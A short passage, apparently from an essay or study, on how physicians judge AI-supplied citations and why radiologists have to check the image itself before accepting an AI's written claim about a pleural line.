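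Some physicians may have judged a citation supportive because the AI had already persuaded them, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. For a radiologist, the equivalent of a citation is the image. A written claim of a pleural line on the left is useful as a check only if the radiologist looks for the line and is prepared to find that it isn't there.
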